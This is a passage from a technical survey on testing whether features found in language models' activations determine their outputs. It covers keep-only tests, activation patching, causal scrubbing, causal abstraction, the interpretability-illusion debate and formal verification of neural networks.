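Liu and Chen used a better test, which forced later units to stay within their natural ranges and checked how much of the answer survived. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on abnormal activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task when they barred the search from the directions that the model normally uses. These figures could be too low because the check is unreliable when each unit stays within its natural range but the combination is abnormal.

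A set of features may also pass a keep-only test because removing the other features removes interference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that a Llama-3B model kept much of its accuracy when researchers zeroed every attention head outside a comparison set labelled "near-zero". Removing the near-zero set did much less harm than removing the circuit the paper proposed. The near-zero heads may therefore have scored well when kept alone because other parts of the model duplicate what they do, or because the zeroed heads had been interfering.

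### Seven models and four targets

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) ran keep-only tests at eight points in the training of seven language models: three sizes of Pythia, OLMo-1B, two sizes of EuroBERT, and ModernCamemBERT. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, they describe editing the output of the MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer, at one token in six layers of each model.

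They decomposed these activations in four ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the activations are largest.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components that vary independently of each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) shifts the activations so that no entry is negative, then builds them from parts that only add.
- Semi-NMF also adds parts in non-negative amounts, but the parts themselves can contain negative numbers.

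For a given model, each method produced the same number of candidate features, about half the number of entries in the activation. This number ranged from 257 to 1,025 across models. The baseline was zero for SVD and semi-NMF, the average for ICA, and a fitted constant for NMF.

Each candidate had a gate between 0 (erased) and 1 (fully kept). An optimiser set the gates on 4,000 text sequences to preserve a target, with a fixed penalty for each open gate. Bernas and colleagues then measured the effect on 3,000 other sequences. They repeated this for four targets. The table shows the median across the seven models, with the total gate opening as a share of the budget. Relative KL is the KL divergence divided by the original model's loss on the correct token.

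| Target that the gates had to preserve | Share of budget kept | Relative KL | Accuracy lost (points) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Predictions from a trained shortcut to the model's output layer | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's own output | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |
| The final model's activation, rebuilt from an earlier checkpoint's features | 28.6% | 0.093 | 2.68 | 1.006 |

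Replacing every activation with the average would give a reconstruction error of 1. The masks that preserved the model's output had an error of about 0.96, so they left about 96% of the activation's variance unexplained, but they changed the output by only 2% of the model's usual loss. Preserving the output evidently doesn't require a good reconstruction.

The 6.6% and 73.0% figures are not quite comparable. Every target used the same penalty per gate, but the targets have different scales, so it can push gates closed more strongly for one target than for another. In 93% of matched comparisons between the two targets, one target's mask was smaller but the other's had lower KL. Bernas and colleagues did not compare masks of equal size or measure how KL rises as the masks shrink.

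Individual results also vary widely around the medians. The masks for the model's own output kept 0.6% of the budget in OLMo-1B and 46.6% in the smallest Pythia model. In EuroBERT-210M, they kept 1.4% of the SVD features but 96.3% of the NMF features. Whether a few features suffice therefore depends partly on the decomposition.

Some of the masks may be small simply because the model barely needs one MLP's output at one token. An MLP adds its output to a running total that the layers share, and these edits did not change the total it was added to or the activations at any other token. In ModernCamemBERT, 31% of the masks for the model's own output had no gate more than half open. The typical reconstruction error was 1.000, but relative KL was still only 0.007. Bernas and colleagues do not report the KL with every gate closed, so we can't tell how much of the preserved behaviour is due to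 the kept features.

The study sets no threshold for sufficiency and gives no single answer on when features become sufficient. In the Pythia models, the masks for the model's own output grew by 25 to 32 percentage points of the budget between the first and last checkpoints, and their effect on the output grew too. In EuroBERT-210M, the effect shrank over training. The cause of the difference is unclear because each model had only one training run and the models differ in data and design.

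### Weighting errors by sensitivity

Bernas and colleagues explain the gap between reconstruction and behaviour with a formula. Let Δ be the difference between the edited activation and the original. For small edits,

KL ≈ ½ · average of ΔᵀGΔ

Here G is a table of sensitivities. It combines how much each logit responds to each entry of the activation with how much those logit changes alter the probabilities. Ordinary reconstruction error counts every direction equally, whereas this formula gives each direction a weight. The approximation is equal to

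½ × (average sensitivity along the error) × (mean squared error)

so a large error in an insensitive direction can matter less than a small one in a sensitive direction.

For example, an activation might consist of two independent numbers, a and b, that both average zero and have standard deviations of 5 and 1, so a accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or 96%. The model's score is 0.02a + 0.5b. When yes and no are about equally likely, the sensitivity along each number is the square of its weight in the score, divided by 4.

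| Kept | Mean squared error | Variance lost | Sensitivity of what is lost | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 1 | 4% | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| b only | 25 | 96% | 0.0001 | 0.00125 |

A mask chosen for reconstruction would keep a, and a mask chosen to preserve the output would keep b. Keeping b gives a KL 25 times lower than keeping a, even though it loses nearly all the variance. Erasing both numbers would give a KL of about 0.0325, so b accounts for about 96% of the effect. The same comparison with all gates closed would help in interpreting the real masks.

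Bernas and colleagues found some evidence for the explanation by measuring how strongly the loss on the correct token responds to each gate. Among masks with at least one gate more than half open, the features behind those gates made up a median of 7.3% of the budget but had 49% of the total squared response. However, the same number of features with the largest activations had slightly more of that response. The formula is also reliable only for small edits, because its possible error grows with the cube of the edit's size, and these edits removed most of the variance. Bernas and colleagues did not measure G itself and offer the explanation as an intuition.

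### Tests for circuits

Researchers also apply keep-only tests to circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs. They run the model with the chosen connections intact and replace the values on all the others. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed statistical tests for three properties that circuits are expected to have.

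- **Equivalence:** The circuit should do as well as the full model. On a random input, each should have about an even chance of beating the other. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit must win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should be useless without it. The performance of what remains after removing the circuit should then be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
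- **Minimality:** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, they added random paths to the circuit, measured how much removing one of the added connections changed the score, and checked whether each original connection mattered more than most of these.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, where the correct circuit is known, and four came from trained models. Of those four, one repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text (induction), one completes the sentences about Mary and John (indirect object), one completes a range of years with a later year (greater-than), and one predicts the next variable name in a Python docstring.

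| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |

It is doubtful that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main results list it as passing, but according to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections are significant.

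No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test, which bears most directly on sufficiency. The indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of inputs, and the others did so on 10% or fewer. But the test measures only how often a circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. A circuit that is always slightly worse fails, and one that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. The independence test is easier to pass with little data, because a circuit passes when the test finds no evidence of dependence, and the induction dataset had only 40 sequences.

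Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. The two circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but a random circuit of that size probably lacks some connection that the task needs. They could also remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

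The choice of baseline also affected the results of Shi and colleagues. When they used values from a similar prompt as the baseline, replacing only the values in the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than replacing every value in the model. This did not happen when the baseline was zero. A likely reason is that replacing everything gives a coherent run on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two conflicting prompts.

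A circuit can also matter for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models and removed them one at a time. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLPs were specific to their tasks, but varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt.

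## When the features are copied from one input to another, does the output follow?

A keep-only test usually replaces every prompt's remainder with the same fixed value. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, uses the remainder from another real input instead. A team runs the model on two inputs, A and B, combines B's feature readings with A's remainder, and runs the later layers on the combined state. If the features determine the output, the model gives B's output whatever A is.

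### One experiment, two descriptions

Most researchers describe this as copying B's features into A's run. We can equally describe it as starting from B and replacing its remainder with A's. Both routes lead to the same state. For linear probes,

mixed state = (the part of B's activation that the probes read) + (the part of A's activation that they don't read)

The mixed state has the same readings as B, so if the two lead to different outputs, they are a counterexample pair and the features do not determine the output. The next table shows two swaps in the three-number model, whose score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3, with h1 and h2 as the features.

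| A | B | Mixed state | B's score and answer | Mixed state's score and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, −1) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, −1) | 5.1, yes | 4.9, yes |
| (3, 1, −1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, −1) | 0.1, yes | −0.1, no |

In the second row, A and B both produce a yes, but the mixed state produces a no. The swap gives us a counterexample pair that we could not have found by running either input alone.

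As we saw earlier, with 20 features even a billion prompts would probably not include two with roughly equal readings. A swap creates the match by copying the features from one prompt to another. A thousand prompts give 999,000 ordered pairs, and each pair lets us compare two states with exactly equal readings. The remainders all come from natural inputs, which is an advantage over replacing them with zeros or averages. But the mixed state may be unlike any that a prompt produces. If so, a failure refutes only a claim that covers such states, as with the keep-only test.

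The random probe, which determined the answer on a list of prompts by giving each one a different reading, also fails the swap test. Its weights were −0.3, −0.8 and 0.5. Copying its reading from (3, 1, 1) into (0.5, 1, −1) moves the score only from −0.10 to −0.04, while the score for (3, 1, 1) is 5.1. The probe fails because the model's own later layers have to turn the reading into an output, so a lookup table can't supply the answer.

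The success rate depends on which pairs are tested. Suppose a model outputs yes for 95% of prompts and no for the rest. A and B then have the same answer in 90.5% of random pairs (0.95² + 0.05²), so swapping a direction that has no effect would still appear to succeed in those pairs. A team should therefore report the rate separately for pairs with different answers. Pairs with the same answer are still worth testing, as the second row of the table shows.

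### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends the swap from one layer to a hypothesis about the whole network. The hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter and which feature each one computes. For example, suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis might be that one unit checks whether the first number is above 3, a second unit does the same for the second number, and a later unit combines the checks with "or", so the third number is irrelevant. If this is right, the first unit's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should work just as well in a run on (8, 0, 4), and vice versa, because both inputs pass the first check.

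The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each part that the hypothesis counts as relevant, pick a random input with the same feature value there.
3. For the irrelevant parts, pick any random input.
4. Repeat this for whatever feeds into each relevant part, until the inputs are reached.
5. Run the model on the resulting patchwork and record its loss.

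If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same. The method directly tests whether the feature determines the output, because it treats all inputs with the same feature value as interchangeable. It doesn't require knowing which directions in the activation hold the feature.

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. On a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%. A more specific hypothesis, whose test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, scored 72%.

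A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, studies induction heads in a two-layer language model. These attention heads help continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, they help the model follow "Durs" with "ley". On a set of prompts where this is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the heads received an unrelated text. The team measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

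In the standard account, what a head copies (the value) and what it searches for (the query) come straight from the tokens, while what it matches against (the key) comes from an earlier head that looks one token back. These three claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% when the team tested them one at a time, but only 35% when it tested them together, so the separate tests had not shown how incomplete the whole explanation was. The combined figure rose to 86% after the team let the head compare three consecutive tokens and receive more information from the first layer.

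Redwood Research lists several weaknesses of causal scrubbing. The method swaps only between inputs whose feature values are exactly equal, which is a problem for continuous features, and it can't test a value that occurs in only one input. It also can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. A hypothesis that is missing something important can still pass, because random swaps can remove harmful interference. For example, if two noise terms are always equal and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Sampling them from separate inputs lowers this to 2, so the scrubbed model may do better than a faithful account would predict.

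The scores are also hard to interpret. In a comment on the post, one of the developers admitted not knowing what a recovery of 20% or 50% means, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris says that the poor scores led the team to abandon interpretability work, which he considers the right decision.

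### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, also covers swaps that should change the output in a particular way. It requires an alignment, which says which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables and how to translate between them. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the following two procedures always give the same result:

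- intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms
- translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Researchers can test only a sample of these interventions.

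*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "and". Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and its hidden values are h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2. It outputs true when h1 + h2 is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

To test whether h1 holds the first input, we copy h1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm now has two true inputs and answers true. The network has h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so it answers false. The first input, x1, equals 0.94h1 + 0.34h2. If we copy that combination instead, the hidden numbers become 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network answers true. The network implements the algorithm, but each variable is spread over both hidden numbers.

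### Learning which directions to swap

It would take far too long to try every direction in a large model. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduce, finds the directions by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Start with a rotation of the activation space.
3. Rotate the activations of a base input and one or more source inputs, copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, and rotate back.
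4. Run the later layers and compare the output with the algorithm's output for the same swap.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the error, and repeat with other inputs.

Geiger and colleagues tested it on a small network that takes four items, w, x, y and z, and outputs whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. The search found directions for the two comparisons with 100% accuracy. This is strong evidence because some swaps should give an answer that neither input gives. For example, if both comparisons are true for input A and both are false for input B, the answer for each input is true, but copying only the first comparison from B into A should give false.

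In this example, the copied feature determines the output only together with the rest of A's state, so a perfect score for one variable doesn't show that the variable determines the output. The two comparisons together should determine it, since the algorithm uses nothing else after that point. Grant and colleagues say the search also sets aside a leftover subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. Swapping only this leftover part tests sufficiency directly, because the output should never change if the chosen features are sufficient.

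A perfect score can also leave unclear which features the directions hold. In a second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. Geiger and colleagues found directions that seemed to hold the relation between the two differing words (for example, that "dog" implies "mammal"), again with 100% accuracy. On closer inspection, the directions held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation.

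### A swap that uses an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 0·h1 + 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries x to the output, because h1 has a weight of zero and h2, which could affect the output, is zero for every input.

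Let A have x = 1 and B have x = 5, so that the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h3 from B into A gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now we copy along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which has the unit vector (0.71, 0.71, 0):

- A's component along this direction is 0.71 and B's is 3.54, a difference of 2.83.
- Adding 2.83 times the unit vector to A's state gives (3, 2, 1).
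- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The swap works perfectly, although neither h1 nor h2 carries the signal in a normal run. Together they look like a single working feature because the swap uses the difference in h1, which has no effect on the output, to change h2, which affects the output but normally never varies.

The combined direction passes a test of determination here. On natural states its reading is 0.71x, which fixes the output. In mixed states, the remainder adds nothing to the output. A's remainder is (0.5, −0.5, 1), so h2 contributes −1 and h3 contributes +1, and the two cancel. The direction fails to determine the output only when all possible activations are allowed, because the output's rates of change, (0, 2, 1), are not a multiple of (1, 1, 0). The illusion is therefore about the mechanism, since a successful swap can show that a feature is sufficient without showing that the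 model normally uses it.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John from the previous section. John is now the one who gives something, so the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, and used a swap along it to shift the model towards the wrong name. They measured how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the right name (100% removes the preference on average) and how often the answer changed.

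| What the swap copies, at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running total that the layers share | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

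Copying the whole MLP activation had no effect, but copying one direction within it nearly halved the preference, as we would expect from an idle pathway. This MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers and only 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output, which leaves plenty of room for such pathways. The direction in the running total looks genuine by comparison.

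Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the concept of an illusion and the evidence for it. They regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry, not as illusions. They argue that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine feature will usually overlap with some of them. They also argue that the toy network can be interpreted in more than one way, because x and x − x + x are the same function. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would make the combined direction the one that carries the signal, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the running total.

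Wu and colleagues also argue that the check in the table's third row, which discards the part of a direction that has no effect, would reject a genuine pathway. Applied to h3 in the toy network, the check leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, that vector has a length of 0.45, and the formula for a swap requires a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their case, but the rescaled swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes the check. The combined direction also passes, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that affects the output. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

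Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. They argue that the search found nothing, because the swap changes only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. Halving the model's preference for the right name can also be trivial. If the name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the answer stays the same. When they repeated the search, they also got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running total. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often send the same signal, so three that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

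Wu and colleagues also criticise a factual-recall experiment in which the team learned a direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only implement the rule "give the source's answer". Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually assumes that features lie along straight directions. As mentioned earlier, Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm that solves it. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

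- The possible inputs can be listed one by one.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every output can be reached from some activation at each layer.
- The network's layers can be lined up with the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover the input from it and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. Since every output has some activation that leads to it, the map can then send each swapped combination to an activation that gives the algorithm's answer, so the map does the computing and the network only turns that activation into an output.

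Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality task with a three-layer network. With linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggests that this layer no longer stores the two comparisons along simple directions. With flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect at every layer. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. On the sentences about two names, the flexible maps matched an algorithm to language models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

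The team therefore has to limit the maps before it sees the scores. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they don't offer a general rule for that trade-off. During training, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance but was sometimes higher, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

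Testing on new kinds of input is another safeguard, since the flexible maps did poorly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. A team can also run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and see how much of the score remains. The theorem matters a lot to a team that keeps searching until some set of features passes, but less to one that swaps probe directions it chose in advance, because that team has no map to fit.

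### Swaps too weak to detect an effect

If a swap changes nothing, the features may not matter, or the swap may have been too weak to show that they do. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tries to separate these explanations by first testing swaps where the answer is known. The main tasks are two-step arithmetic problems in which a model works out b from two digits, then uses b to calculate a. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, copying b's directions from another problem made it write the other problem's b in 61% of pairs, while copying random directions never did.

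Another task asks for the capital of the country a given city is in. The model never writes the country's name, but swapping the directions for the country between inputs changed the answer in 79 percentage points more pairs than swapping random directions did. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But replacing the entire state at that token didn't change the answer, so the answer no longer depended on the information there.

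Swaps are less reliable when a calculated value overlaps with the inputs. The directions for b also contain traces of the digits in the question, so swapping b may just copy a digit. In problems that the model answers through written steps, an ordinary swap changed the final answer in 28% to 35% of pairs, compared with 1% to 3% after Merin removed the copied digit's directions from the swap.

We can't tell from the low figure whether the language model uses b at that point. Merin ran the reduced swap on five small transformers known to use an unwritten value, and it detected the value in only three. At a variance share of 0.005, it detected the value in none of them. Removing the copied digit prevented a false positive but also removed much of the test's power.

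Merin counts a value as used only if a swap beats a random one by at least 10 percentage points, and as unused only if the upper end of the estimate's range is below 2 points. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, swapping an unwritten sum changed the answer in 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for random directions, so Merin leaves the case unresolved. A similar rule would also have left undecided the 4.2% figure that Makelov and Wu disagree about.

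A negative result means more when the swap is as strong as possible. In problems that Qwen2.5-7B answered without written steps, Merin replaced the whole state at every layer for five consecutive tokens. This changed the answer to the one implied by a different value of b in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token of a number in the question changed the answer in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could clearly detect an effect. The model evidently doesn't carry b by itself through those five tokens.

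The number of directions also affects a swap's strength. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* gives the example of a vision-language model that sees a Canadian flag and has to name the country's capital. The intervention replaces the part of the activation along the directions for "Canada" and "Australia" with the corresponding part from a run on an Australian flag, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then answers "Canberra", the country directions affect the answer. The effects generally grew when the study used more directions for each concept, such as "bike", "road" and "riders" for a bicycle. Larger sets transfer more of the concept, but they also come closer to replacing the whole activation, and a full replacement gives the target's answer without showing that a small set of features is sufficient.

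The same study's capital-city test, described in the first section, restored the country components into a run on a plain grey image, so the remainder contained little about any competing country. A swap is a harder test because the remainder still comes from the Canadian flag. If the model also stores "Canada" somewhere the chosen directions miss, it may still answer "Ottawa". Determination requires the same output whatever the remainder contains, so the swap is the right test for it.

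## Can it be proved that no two states share the features but differ in output?

A probe set can pass a swap test on a million pairs of states and still fail on an untested pair. A proof has to cover every pair in the scope. If the scope is small and finite, a computer can check them all. For some kinds of network, a solver can also settle the question for infinitely many states at once, but so far only for networks much smaller than a language model.

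### Checking every case

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, use an exhaustive check to study agents, AI systems that choose a series of actions in a game or a workplace task. Their probes are questions put to the model, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is holding, not readings of its activations. A simulator supplies the correct answers.

A situation may have several acceptable actions. Li and colleagues call the questions sufficient for a group of situations with the same correct answers if some action is acceptable in all of them. Comparing situations two at a time is not enough to show this. Suppose three situations share every answer, and their acceptable actions are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two share an action, but no action is acceptable in all three. An agent that knows only the answers must act the same way in each situation,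 so it will be wrong in at least one.

Checking pairs of states is enough to prove determination. A model has one output in each state, so if every pair of states that share the features has the same output, all the states that share them do. Pairs are also enough if each state has a range of acceptable scores, because when every two of a finite number of ranges overlap, all of them have a point in common.

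Li and colleagues generated situations in which the facts provably determine the action. In each one, a household robot or a refund agent has four numbered rules and must apply the first whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. A history of events establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four of them decide which rule applies, and the other four suggest actions that the rules don't call for. Enumerating the 16 possible combinations of the four relevant facts confirmed that each leaves exactly one right action out of nine.

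Most of the tested systems choose from a list of options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often two of them, JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, chose the right action in 1,200 test situations.

| What the model received | JEV | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| All eight facts, without the history | 100% | 99.4% |
| The history and the four relevant facts | 97.4% | 96.7% |
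| The history and the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% | 70.5% |

Both models could read the facts from the history with at least 97% accuracy and could apply the rules to a list of facts, but they often failed when they had to do both at once. In 125 of JEV's 251 errors when given the history alone, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, and in 103 it acted on a true but irrelevant fact. When a short program applied the rules to JEV's answers about the facts, it chose the right action 99.6% of the time. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly from the history in 92.8% of situations, and most of its errors involved a misread fact.

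The four facts determine the right action but not the action JEV takes. Adding irrelevant facts lowered JEV's accuracy although the four facts did not change, so JEV must have chosen different actions in some cases where all four were the same.

On 19,663 situations from existing benchmarks, the six most accurate systems made 73% to 85% of their errors after answering every question correctly. These errors are harder to interpret because the questions may have left out something needed for the decision.

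### Too many cases to check

Even a small task can have too many cases to check one by one. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses such as "x1 or not x2", with up to five variables, so there are up to 10^20 possible formulas. They describe the first layer as splitting the formula into clauses and the second as trying out different assignments of true and false to the variables.

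To compare the description with the network, they use two kinds of function. An abstraction function reads features from an activation, as a probe does, and a concretization function turns features back into an activation. They then require four things:

- The features read after each step match those that the description computes from the input.
- Each step of the description gives the right features when it starts from the features read just before that step.
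- The network's output stays the same if the description does all the work up to some step and the network does the rest.
- The output stays the same if the description replaces a single step.

Each requirement may fail on a small share of inputs, ε. The third tests sufficiency, because the later layers receive an activation built from the features alone. If the first and third held without exception, the features would determine the output on those inputs. Checking each step separately is not enough, because a 1% error rate at each of ten steps could add up to 10%.

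Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a sample of inputs, with a confidence interval. If none of 10,000 random formulas violated a requirement, the violation rate would be below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Among 10^20 formulas, up to 3 × 10^16 could still violate it.

### Two copies of the late layers

A solver can search for a counterexample pair without listing the states. We write the late layers out twice, once for a state h and once for a state h′, and ask for values that meet three conditions:

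- Both states are in scope.
- Every probe has the same reading on h and h′.
- The top answer is yes for h and no for h′.

A solver can apply Padoa's method by searching for two states that share the features but differ in output. Any pair it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that no such pair exists, the features determine the output for every state in the scope.

In the three-number model, the score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3 and the probes read h1 and h2. The two copies therefore share h1 and h2 and differ only in the third number:

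- 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3 > 0
- 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3′ ≤ 0

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives 0.1(h3 − h3′) > 0, which holds whenever h3 is larger than h3′. The earlier pair (0.5, 1, 1) and (0.5, 1, −1) is one solution. If the scope requires h3 = h1 in both copies, then h3 and h3′ are equal, the subtraction gives 0 > 0, and no solution exists. By Farkas' lemma, any set of linear inequalities without a solution has a weighted sum that produces a contradiction like this one, so anyone can check the proof by computing that sum.

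Most networks also contain non-linear units. The simplest common one is the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which ReLUs are on in each copy, the rest is linear and the problem is easy. But if the late layers have n ReLUs, the two copies have 2^(2n) combinations of on and off. Good solvers rule out many combinations at a time, but not always enough to make the problem tractable.

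Checking a property of a network built from linear steps and ReLUs is NP-complete in general, as Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) explain in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The two-copy question is an instance of this problem, because two copies side by side form a larger network. It is no easier in the worst case, because with no probes it becomes the question of whether the answer ever changes, which is already NP-complete.

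The largest networks in the main experiments of a recent study of certified explanations, described below, had 14 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, or 700 in total. With 200 ReLUs per layer, more of the methods timed out. A single MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units per token, and a two-copy check would double that number.

### Exponentials and an open problem

Transformers also use softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for a number a is e^a divided by the sum of the exponentials of the whole list. A softmax at the end of the network doesn't affect the top answer, because it keeps the logits in the same order. But attention, the step that moves information between tokens, uses softmax in every layer.

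We can still write the two-copy question as a formula about real numbers if we allow exponentials as well as addition, multiplication and "less than". The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether each such formula is true if it contains no exponentials. In the 1950s, he asked whether an algorithm can also do this for formulas with exponentials.

Isac and colleagues prove that an algorithm that always answers the verification question correctly for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU exists exactly if Tarski's exponential problem has a positive answer. Their theorem does not mention softmax, but for two numbers a and b, the softmax weight of a is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is the sigmoid of a − b. A method that worked for every network with softmax would therefore have to work for sigmoid networks too. Conversely, a positive answer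 to Tarski's problem would cover softmax networks as long as their other operations can be written in the same terms.

Tarski's problem appears to be open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture limits how many algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still treats Tarski's problem as a conjecture. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026) cites a proof of only a weak version of Schanuel's conjecture.

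This matters less in practice, because small errors are usually acceptable. Deciding whether a network's output can come within a chosen tolerance of a certain value is NP-complete for smooth units as well as for ReLUs. The remaining difficulty is in borderline cases, such as two states whose scores are almost exactly zero.

A real model also rounds its numbers, so it has finitely many states and Tarski's problem does not strictly apply to it. But because of this rounding, a proof about exact real numbers describes an idealised version of the model. Solvers can represent rounding exactly, but this makes reliable solving much more difficult, according to *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026).

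### Regions where the answer is certain

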